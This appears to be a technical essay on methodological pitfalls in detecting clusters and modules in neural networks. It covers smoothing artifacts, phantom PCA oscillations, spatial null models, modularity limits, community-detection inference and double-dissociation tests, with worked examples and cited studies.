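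Suppose six neurons produce fresh, independent noise in every round. The graph joins all fifteen pairs, with weight p inside the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and weight q between them, scaled so that p + q = 1. Each round smooths the noise with a = 10. It then gives every pair a new weight inversely proportional to the average squared difference between the two neurons. The contrast between the groups has eigenvalue 6q, and the four modes inside the groups have eigenvalue 3. If R is the ratio p/q, one round changes it to

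new R = ⅓ [(31/(1 + 60/(1 + R)))² + 2]

Starting from R = 20, the ratio rises to 22, 26 and 31, and eventually settles at about 183. Starting from R = 10, it falls to 8.4, 6.5 and 4.6, and eventually reaches 1, where the groups have vanished. The threshold between these outcomes is about 15. The noise is the same in both cases, so whether there are groups at the end depends only on the starting graph.

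The strength of the smoothing limits this effect. With a = 1, the groups fade from every starting ratio. In a real network the loop could be stronger than in the model, because the neurons do not start afresh in each round and the penalty keeps acting on activations it has already smoothed. However, the task loss pushes apart neurons that have to carry different information. Tong and colleagues describe this as a repulsive force. It does not preserve differences the task doesn't need, so redundant neurons can merge with little increase in the task loss.

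Two checks would expose this problem. One is to start the procedure from several random graphs and see whether it ends with the same groups. The other is to look for those groups in a network trained without the penalty. Testing on held-out data would not expose the problem, because new inputs pass through the same smoothed network and would show the same groups.

### Waves in principal components

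The modes of a chain graph, such as a sequence of time steps or tokens, are cosine waves. For n nodes, mode k has the value cos(πk(i − ½)/n) at position i, up to scaling. Smoothed noise on a chain therefore has principal components that look like oscillations, even though nothing in the data oscillates. Plotting the first two non-constant components against each other gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. This curve is easy to mistake for a path that the system follows.

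*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) demonstrated the problem for neuroscience. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that these phantom oscillations arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when the same signal occurs with different delays. Very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components, which makes it hard to say what a component means or where it came from.

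Delays can do this without any smoothing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation. Suppose every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t) with its own strength aᵢ. One component then describes the whole population. If neuron i has a small time shift τᵢ, its response is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. The shifts have added a component shaped like z′, which rises and then dips, and the next term of the expansion adds one shaped like the second derivative. Recordings that researchers pool from different sessions commonly have such shifts. A researcher who took the extra components for separate signals in the brain would be wrong.

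The connection with waves is exact when the correlation between two points depends only on their separation and the ends of the chain are joined. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems on a regular lattice, where the components correspond to the lattice's Fourier modes. The shape of the components then reflects the system's symmetry, and only the variances distinguish one system from another.

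Shuffling the time points is a poor control here because it also removes the smoothness, so real data will always look more wave-like than the shuffled version. Random signals with the same smoothness are a better comparison. A real oscillation should also be visible without PCA, as a peak at one frequency in single recordings. More flexible methods can also produce false structure. Dyer and Kording mention jPCA, a method designed to find rotating activity, which can find rotations that do not exist.

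The same caution applies to language models. Lubana and colleagues found that activations on neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so PCA on the hidden states of one long text could easily produce waves.

### Comparing two smooth maps

Smoothness also distorts tests of whether two maps are related. To test whether a map of gene expression matches a map of brain activity, for example, researchers often correlate the two over a few hundred regions, then shuffle one map many times to see how large a correlation could arise by chance. Shuffling treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions are usually alike. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* points out that this likeness is partly biological and partly due to the smoothing that researchers apply to the scans.

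NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a 2026 benchmark of software for comparing brain maps, measures how often unrelated smooth maps appear correlated. Following a method that Markello and Misic introduced in 2021, it draws 500 pairs of unrelated random smooth maps and counts how many appear significantly correlated at the 5 per cent level. When significance was tested by simple shuffling, 60 to 70 per cent of the pairs did. The maps had only about 10 effective degrees of freedom, whether they were divided into 70 regions or 400. With 10 degrees of freedom, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at this level, compared with 0.14 for 200 independent regions.

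A spatial null model fixes most of this by generating random maps that are as smooth as the original. One kind, the spin test, rotates the map over the surface of a sphere. NiSpace's default, which is closer to graph signal processing, writes the map as a sum of eigenvectors of a matrix based on the distances between regions, then flips the signs of the coefficients at random. The same method works with graph Fourier modes. The Dirichlet energy is the sum of λc² over the modes, where c is a mode's coefficient, so flipping signs moves the activity around the graph without changing its smoothness.

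At realistic levels of smoothness, the default methods brought the false positive rate to about 5 per cent. They did worse on very smooth maps, as Markello and Misic had also found. Such a map has nearly all its variance in two or three eigenvectors. The signs of three coefficients can be flipped in only eight ways, so there are too few distinct random maps to compare with. The block signal on the two triangles is an extreme case, because flipping its one large coefficient just swaps the triangles. The spatial methods also gave too many false positives on maps with no smoothness, because the random maps they generate are always smooth.

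Interpretability researchers make many comparisons of this kind. They might correlate a map of category selectivity with a map of ablation damage over the units of a topographic network, or correlate two features' activity over the tokens of a text. Testing either correlation by shuffling single units or tokens would be too lenient. For text, a simple alternative is to pair one feature's activity in one document with the other feature's activity in a different document.

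### Groups in graphs that have none

Clustering can produce artifacts even without smoothing. A method told to find k groups returns k groups, whether or not the graph has them. On a chain that joins nodes 1 to 6 in order, spectral clustering with k = 2 gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the same partition it gives on the two triangles. The partition alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two graphs, but the normalised cut does, at 0.40 for the chain and 0.033 for the triangles.

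Maximising the modularity score Q avoids a preset k. But the chance level built into Q applies to a partition chosen in advance, while the algorithm searches a vast number of partitions for the best one. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed how large the effect is in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. A random graph of 200 nodes, with a 2 per cent chance of a link between any two, can typically be divided into seven equal groups with about 36 links inside each. A random division would put about 8 links inside each group. Chance fluctuations in the links are small, but there are so many possible partitions that some partition will fit them well.

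Several graphs without communities score as high as the two triangles or higher:

| Graph | Partition | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles joined by a weak edge | The triangles | 0.48 |
| Random graph, 200 nodes with about 4 links each | The seven groups above | about 0.49 |
| 16 × 16 grid, as for image patches | Sixteen 4 × 4 squares | 0.74 |
| Ring of 100 nodes | Ten arcs of 10 nodes | 0.80 |

In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a common rule that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates modules. All these graphs would satisfy this rule. They also note that a value of Q is meaningful only when compared with the value for a random graph of the same size.

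Modularity (Q) is most misleading for sparse graphs. A random graph of 16,000 nodes, about the size of a small SAE dictionary, has a Q of 0.62 if nodes average four links and 0.21 if they average twenty, according to an approximate formula from Guimerà and colleagues. Researchers often keep only the strongest edges of a co-activation graph, and this step alone can raise Q.

The usual control is to rewire the graph by swapping the ends of randomly chosen edges, which keeps every node's degree, and then run the same search on the rewired copies. Shuffling a neural network's weights within layers serves a similar purpose, though it doesn't keep the degrees. How much a null model should preserve depends on the question. *Null models in network neuroscience* describes a range from liberal models, which preserve few properties of a network, to conservative ones, which preserve many.

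When the edges come from activity, an even simpler test is to find the groups using half of the inputs and compute their Q on a graph built from the held-out half. If the links of the 200-node random graph were drawn again, the same seven groups would have about 8 internal links each instead of 36, and Q would fall to about zero, because the groups were fitted to chance patterns in the original links.

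The ring fails the rewiring test. Each node keeps exactly two links, so every rewired copy is another ring or a set of separate rings and scores about as high. The grid passes both tests even though it has no natural place to cut. Its links follow a real pattern, so it scores higher than its rewired copies and would score just as high on new data.

### Missing groups and rival partitions

Maximising Q can also miss obvious groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy imagine 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. The nodes in each group are all linked to each other, and a single link joins each group to the next. The correct partition has a Q of 0.876, but merging the groups in pairs gives 0.888. In general, two groups can merge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole graph. In this example the threshold is 12.8, and each group has 10 internal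 links.

The limit grows with the graph, so whether an algorithm finds a group depends on unrelated nodes. In a graph of SAE features with 100,000 links, the limit is 224 internal links. Even a group of 21 features that are all linked to each other could be merged with a neighbour, because it has only 210 internal links. Groups with many outside links can be merged even when they have far more internal links, up to a quarter of all the links in the graph.

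The resolution parameter shifts the preference between large and small groups. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) argues that adjusting it fails as a remedy in realistic networks, because maximising Q tends both to merge small groups and to split large ones, and no single setting avoids both. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend examining each group for smaller groups inside it. This check also needs a control, because even a random graph can be divided with a high Q.

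No efficient algorithm is likely to find the partition with the highest modularity every time. Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that the problem is NP-complete, so practical algorithms look for good partitions instead, and which one they return often depends on a random seed. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) found in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that the number of distinct high-scoring partitions typically grows exponentially with the size of the network, often with none clearly the best. This helps explain why many algorithms achieve high scores but disagree about the groups.

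In the ring of 100 nodes, moving every boundary one step along gives another partition with a Q of exactly 0.80, and there are ten such partitions. Any two neighbours are together in nine of them and apart in one. If we ran the algorithm with many seeds and recorded how often each pair ended up together, the results would look the same all the way round, and we would correctly conclude that the ring has no natural boundaries, which a single run would not show.

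Stability across seeds does not prove that clusters reflect real structure. Peixoto (2021) shows that combining many partitions can yield a consensus even for a random graph. In the smoothed noise above, clustering would return the same two triangles with every seed.

In *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, Moradi (2025) groups input variables that often influence a model's predictions together. He chooses the rule for drawing edges and the number of edges to keep by maximising stability, which he measures as the agreement between partitions of resampled data, provided that the modularity (Q) reaches some minimum. This guards against groups that depend on a few data points. But with 200 variables and ten links each, a random graph would reach a Q of about 0.29, so a low minimum would exclude little. Stability is also no longer independent evidence once it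 has guided the choice of settings, so it would have to be measured again on held-out data.

Moradi also offers a permutation test for individual edges, which shuffles one variable's contributions across the data points. The test is reasonable for the tables of separate cases he studies, but on consecutive tokens it would have the same flaw as shuffling the regions of a brain map.

### Describing a graph and inferring how it arose

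Peixoto traces many of these problems to confusion between descriptive and inferential aims. Descriptive methods, such as modularity maximisation and spectral clustering, look for a partition that scores well on some criterion. Inferential methods start from a model of how the graph could have arisen and infer which groups, if any, the evidence supports. In the best-known model, the stochastic block model, the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups.

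In the random graph of 200 nodes, knowing the seven groups shortens the description of the roughly 400 links from about 2,826 bits to about 2,444, because links are more common inside the groups. But recording which group each node belongs to takes over 500 bits, more than the 382 saved, so the groups make the whole description longer. An inferential method that counts the full length would therefore report a single group. A method that maximises Q doesn't count the bits needed to record the groups. In one of Peixoto's examples, a descriptive method finds 15 groups in a random graph.

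Comparing a graph's Q with that of rewired copies tests the graph, not the partition, so it does not fully solve the problem with descriptive methods. Suppose 20 nodes of a large graph form one dense group and all the other links are random. The graph may well score higher than its rewired copies, but most of the groups the algorithm returns will be spurious. Peixoto concludes that researchers should generally avoid descriptive methods when they want to explain a network.

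He does allow them for other purposes, and suggests asking whether the result would lose its value if the graph turned out to be completely random. An engineer's division of a circuit between chips would keep its value, because it would still save wiring. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017), in *Different approaches to community detection*, argue more broadly for choosing the method by its purpose, and warn that similar mathematics can hide different reasons for looking for groups. There is also no agreed definition of a community. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call the problem ill-defined and say there is no universal way to validate an algorithm.

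Inferential methods also depend on their models. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018), which compares 16 methods, cites a theorem that no method can be best on all networks, so a method that does better on some must do worse on others. A simple block model assumes that links are independent once the groups are known. The correlation graphs used in interpretability violate this assumption, since two neurons that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. An inferential method may therefore find more groups in such a graph than the data justify.

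It would also accept the two triangles in a large enough graph of smoothed noise. The correlations do contain those groups, but the error occurred earlier, when the filter produced the correlations. Only a control that repeats the whole pipeline, including the smoothing, can detect this error.

A descriptive method may be good enough for a researcher who groups neurons to decide which to ablate. The partition supplies candidate groups, which the researcher can test by ablating them on new prompts and comparing the results with matched random controls. The validity of this test doesn't depend on how the researcher found the groups. A poor partition wastes experiments, but it need not lead to a false conclusion unless the researcher tests many groups and reports only the ones that showed an effect.

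## Whether a cluster of units is a computational module

The units of a cluster that passes every control described so far might be densely connected to each other, behave alike, or carry out one computation together. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A small network shows how they come apart. It has two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, and it computes the sum and the difference of its inputs. Neurons 1 and 2 copy the input x₁, and neurons 3 and 4 copy x₂. The outputs are:

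```
y₁ = h₁ + h₃ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = h₂ − h₄ = x₁ − x₂
```

Neurons 1 and 2 always have the same activation, and so do 3 and 4, so a co-activation graph gives the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}. But the sum output depends on neurons 1 and 3, and the difference output depends on neurons 2 and 4. Removing {1, 3} destroys the sum and leaves the difference intact, whereas removing {1, 2} damages both outputs. The two groupings tie in a graph built from the weights. All eight weights have an absolute value of 1, and the edges form a ring through the eight nodes. The lowest normalised cut into two groups is 0.5, and four cuts achieve it, two that group the neurons by input and two that group them by output.

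### Similar inputs and similar effects

Lange and colleagues found the same conflict in trained networks. They clustered the neurons of small MNIST classifiers, which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using four measures of similarity. Two "upstream" measures compare how inputs drive the neurons, and two "downstream" measures compare how the neurons affect the output.

| Measure | Family | Two neurons are similar if |
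|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | Their activations vary together across images |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | The same small changes to the pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Small changes to either neuron shift the ten outputs in the same way |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | The effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the activation of the other |

The last measure is the second derivative ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the loss. All four measures ignore sign. The researchers also normalised each one, making eight measures in total. They then looked for the partition with the highest modularity score Q and compared the partitions of each layer in 249 trained networks.

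Measures from the same family usually gave similar clusters, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones. The researchers had predicted that all the measures would give broadly similar clusters.

The agreement within each family is weaker evidence than it seems, especially for the downstream measures, which already agreed in networks with random weights. This follows from their formulas. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each neuron. For a single image, output sensitivity is J'J. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is J'HJ, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Both measures therefore depend on J, even before training. The upstream measures agreed only after training, so their agreement is more informative.

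Digit recognition also has no obvious sub-tasks, so there may be no correct partition for the two families to find. Still, the result shows that "neurons with similar functions" is ambiguous unless a researcher specifies upstream or downstream similarity. Most co-activation graphs use upstream similarity. ADAG, the neuron-clustering system described earlier, requires both, which is cautious but would leave the four-neuron example with no edges.

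Units can also behave alike because they are redundant. Lange and colleagues attribute the high Q of networks trained with dropout to groups of nearly identical units, since the number of clusters barely changed. Such a group forms a very clear cluster, but it may do no more than one neuron could.

### How separate two sub-networks must be

A densely connected group of units might still develop a separate function if its connections to other groups are sparse enough. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) measured how sparse those connections must be. They built networks from two densely connected sub-networks of 100 neurons each, and gave each sub-network its own handwritten digit as input. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits had the same parity. Each sub-network could therefore recognise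 its own digit and needed only one bit from the other.

If p is the fraction of possible connections between the sub-networks that exist, the modularity score is

Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which has a maximum of 0.5. The researchers measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Bottleneck.** They passed each sub-network's output through five neurons and retrained the final readout to name one digit or the other. Without the bottleneck, a retrained readout performed very well even if the recurrent weights were random.
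- **Weight mask.** They searched for the 5 per cent of weights that best named one digit, and counted how many were in each sub-network.
- **Correlation.** They measured how similar a sub-network's states were for pairs of inputs that shared one digit.

| Fraction of connections (p) | Connections each way | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 1,760 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 0.11 | about 1,100 | 0.40 | Weight-mask measure starts to rise substantially |
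| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | Bottleneck and correlation measures start to rise |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.4999 | Highest |

Under the common rule that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates modules, networks with almost no specialisation would count as modular. Even the two triangles from the first section, with a Q of 0.48, would fall short of the stricter threshold. A likely reason is that Q depends on the proportion of connections that run between the groups, while communication depends on their number. One connection is enough to send one bit, and 100 connections could send the activation of every neuron in a sub-network.

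These thresholds are not universal. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used sub-networks of 25 neurons and varied the design. Specialisation was still weak at a Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum Q. It was stronger when the sub-networks were small, when the two digits were independent and when each sub-network received only its own digit. It was also stronger when the sub-networks shared a readout, and in that case it did not require such extreme limits.

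The 2021 networks had separate readouts, and the more confident sub-network gave the network's answer. One sub-network often gave most of the answers, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and advising are also different functions, but their measures count this division as low specialisation.

Specialisation also changed over time. With many connections, it fell as soon as the sub-networks began to communicate, and it kept falling when the images were noisy. A cluster's function may therefore depend on when the researcher measures it.

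None of these measures tests the original task directly. The 2025 study disabled one sub-network at a time, but it measured the effect on a newly trained readout that named the digits. The results therefore show where information about each digit is available, but not necessarily which sub-network the original task depends on.

### Separating weights without dividing the task

The penalty that Golechha and colleagues used to keep weights within preset blocks did not make the blocks more specialised. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) repeated the comparison with ordinary networks on 100 classes of photographs, using four blocks of neurons in a layer. The mutual information between an image's class and its most active block was 0.036 in ordinary networks and 0.049 with the penalty, out of a possible 1.39 (ln 4).

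In their own method, the blocks compete and only the most active one stays on for each image. This raised the mutual information to 0.649, with accuracy within about one percentage point of the ordinary network's. Part of the advantage over the other networks is built into the training loss, which rewards a clear choice of block for each image and even use of the blocks. The loss doesn't, however, use the class labels to choose a block.

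The ablation results are less one-sided. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the block that was most often the most active for it. They then removed each block and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes with the loss on all others:

| Training | Difference in second layer | Difference in third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Penalty on weights between blocks | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
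| Competition between blocks | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

So the penalised blocks had larger class-specific effects than the ordinary blocks. But in the third layer, one penalised block was responsible for 86 of the 100 classes, so the penalty had not divided the task in a useful way. Even arbitrary blocks, like those in the ordinary network, should show some class-specific effect, because removing the most active block for a class removes the most activity. These ablations also come from a single training run of each network.

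### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists usually show that two functions are separate by finding a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs the first function and spares the second, while damage to another part does the reverse. Either result alone could mean that one task is more fragile, but fragility can't explain both. This test is stricter than the test of importance that Hod and colleagues applied to their clusters. Xu's cluster in OLMoE failed even the test of importance, since removing it improved the model's predictions.

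Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn the standard into an index:

index = smaller of the two intended accuracy drops − larger of the two unintended drops

Negative values count as zero. For example, if removing part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task 1 and 5 on task 2, and removing part B lowers it by 10 on task 1 and 40 on task 2, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

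They applied it to a known puzzle about recurrent networks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained such networks on many short tasks from neuroscience experiments. The neurons formed clusters that specialised in different tasks if they used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but not if they used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. In 2024, Driscoll and colleagues suggested that tanh networks do have functional structure, but that it doesn't line up with individual neurons.

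Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 of these tasks and compared two that have nothing in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must choose the stronger of two stimuli. They multiplied the network's state by a matrix and split the result into three blocks of coordinates, one for each task and one for everything else. They trained the matrix so that a simple readout from each task's block could produce that task's answer. To ablate a block, they set its coordinates to zero at every time step, converted the state back and let the network continue.

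| What the parts are | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by an invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The neuron groups in the table come from ranking neurons by how much their activity varies in each task. A learned assignment of neurons to groups raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore has parts that meet the standard reasonably well, but they are subspaces, each spread over many neurons. The index cannot reach 1 here because random guessing would still be right about a fifth of the time.

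### Why neurons may be the wrong nodes

Rotation can hide even a perfect division from a graph of neurons. Take a linear network that copies x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂ through one hidden neuron each. Its weight graph has two separate pieces, so its Fiedler value is 0. Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and adjust the outgoing weights to match:

```
h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2      y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = x₁
h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2      y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = x₂
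```

The network computes exactly the same function, but every hidden neuron now connects to every input and output with a weight of absolute value 0.71. The Fiedler value is 1.41, and removing either hidden neuron damages both outputs. The two modules still exist along the directions h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂.

Clustering a neuron graph can only group whole neurons, whatever the edges measure. If a module is a subspace that is not aligned with the neuron axes, no partition of the graph can isolate it. A failure to find modules among neurons is therefore weak evidence that a network has none.

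How much this matters depends on the layer. In an ordinary layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change what the network computes. Training can therefore favor solutions that align functions with neurons, and it seems to have largely done so in the softplus network. The residual stream of a transformer has no such function acting on its individual coordinates, so there is less reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful units.

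Using SAE features as nodes avoids part of the problem, because a feature can point in any direction. But SAE training optimizes these directions to reconstruct activations with few active features, not to separate one computation from another.

### Whether the search creates the separation

A flexible enough search might find a double dissociation in any network. This is easy with a linear readout. Suppose output A is h₁ + h₂ and output B is h₁, and we use the coordinates a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁. Setting a to zero while holding b fixed changes the state from (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, −h₁), which destroys A and leaves B intact. Setting b to zero while holding a fixed changes it to (0, h₁ + h₂), which destroys B and leaves A intact. This is a perfect double dissociation, although both outputs depend on neuron h₁.

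The same construction works for any two linear outputs that depend on different directions. A rotation could not separate the two outputs here, because their directions are 45 degrees apart and a rotation preserves angles. A separation that needs a general linear map is therefore weaker evidence than one that needs only a rotation.

The recurrent networks are a harder test because the ablation happens at every time step and the network must keep computing with the altered state. Saha and colleagues also tested their method on pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, where it should fail. The best index for any linear map was 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh. This is also evidence against a simpler explanation for the main result, that the ablation could impair one task alone by erasing that task's input cue. The overlapping tasks have separate cues too, but the method could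 not separate those tasks.

Further controls used ten tanh networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. Learned linear maps gave an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts gave 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010. In these networks, only learned linear maps, the most flexible method, separated the two functions, while groups of neurons and rotations did not.

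The researchers measured every ablation on 500 held-out trials per task. Their training procedure kept whichever version of the matrix did best on a rough version of the index, so the separation could have existed only in the trials used for the search. Testing on held-out trials rules that out, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best of several settings. The 0.47 for tanh is the highest value among all the subspace sizes and limits on the linear map that the researchers tried. The overlapping tasks also had this advantage, so the comparison between the two is still fair.

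The subspaces were not completely self-contained either. In the motion and colour networks, removing the motion subspace reduced motion accuracy from 87 to 51 per cent, which is about chance, while colour accuracy fell only to 84 per cent. But removing everything outside the two subspaces reduced both accuracies to about 72 per cent, so the tasks also rely on something they share outside the subspaces.

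The same networks show why decoding can't replace ablation. A single direction in the network's state predicted the motion signal well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. They tested these subspaces only by checking which images or sentences were close together in them. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model processes them separately.

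### A microprocessor with known modules

A real double dissociation can still lead to the wrong description of a part. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, including where its registers (small stores for numbers) and arithmetic unit are.

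The researchers removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip could find one transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs and another that only *Space Invaders* needs, which would be a double dissociation.

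No transistor is specialised for a game, though. Each helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two bits, and the games differ in which operations they need. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if the chip had performed a single operation repeatedly. Prompts can mislead in the same way as games. A cluster that is necessary for a language model to answer questions about capitals, but not to translate, may carry out a general operation that only the first set of prompts requires.

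Other methods had similar problems. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but had no direct role in setting it. An earlier study clustered some of the transistors by their wiring and position, and found groups that store the chip's state or control its registers, but these groups don't explain how the chip processes an instruction.

The comparison is limited because removing one transistor is a much smaller intervention than removing a cluster, and a chip has little of the redundancy of a brain or a trained network. Jonas and Kording concede that removing larger pieces might roughly separate functions, but argue that locating a function is only a first step. Engineers understand a module of the chip because they know how its outputs depend on its inputs. For a cluster in a neural network, the corresponding test would be to predict its output on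 new inputs, replace the cluster with that prediction and check whether the network still works.

### Wiring and signalling in a worm

Researchers have mapped the connections between the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which allows a direct test of whether a wiring diagram predicts how signals travel. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs, in 113 animals. In 1,310 pairs (6 per cent), the second neuron responded reliably enough to meet a strict statistical standard.

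Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, but many directly connected pairs met a separate standard for having no functional connection.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the wiring diagram and their signs from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Over all pairs, however, the R² was below zero, which means predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measured responses improved the match, but it remained poor as long as the model could use only the connections in the wiring diagram.

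This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread to neurons they aren't directly connected to. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling, the wiring diagram matched the responses somewhat better, though still not well. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than anatomy did. The animals were immobilised, and responses varied between trials, so the atlas describes signalling under particular conditions rather than a fixed property of each pair of neurons.

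The communities also seem to depend on whether the network is based on wiring or signalling. An earlier analysis divided the measured signalling network into six communities. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 study, reports that these differ meaningfully from the communities in a simulation based on the wiring diagram. The two sets of neurons don't fully match, so the comparison is approximate.

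Every influence in an artificial network passes through operations that the researcher can inspect, whereas chemicals in the worm can bypass the wiring. The network's weight graph should therefore be a better guide to how neurons affect one another than the worm's wiring diagram. But one neuron's effect on another still depends on the input and on every route between them. The worm experiment would be easy to repeat on a language model by changing each neuron's activation slightly and recording how all the later neurons respond over many texts. One could then compare the clusters in the graph of these responses with those in the weight graph.
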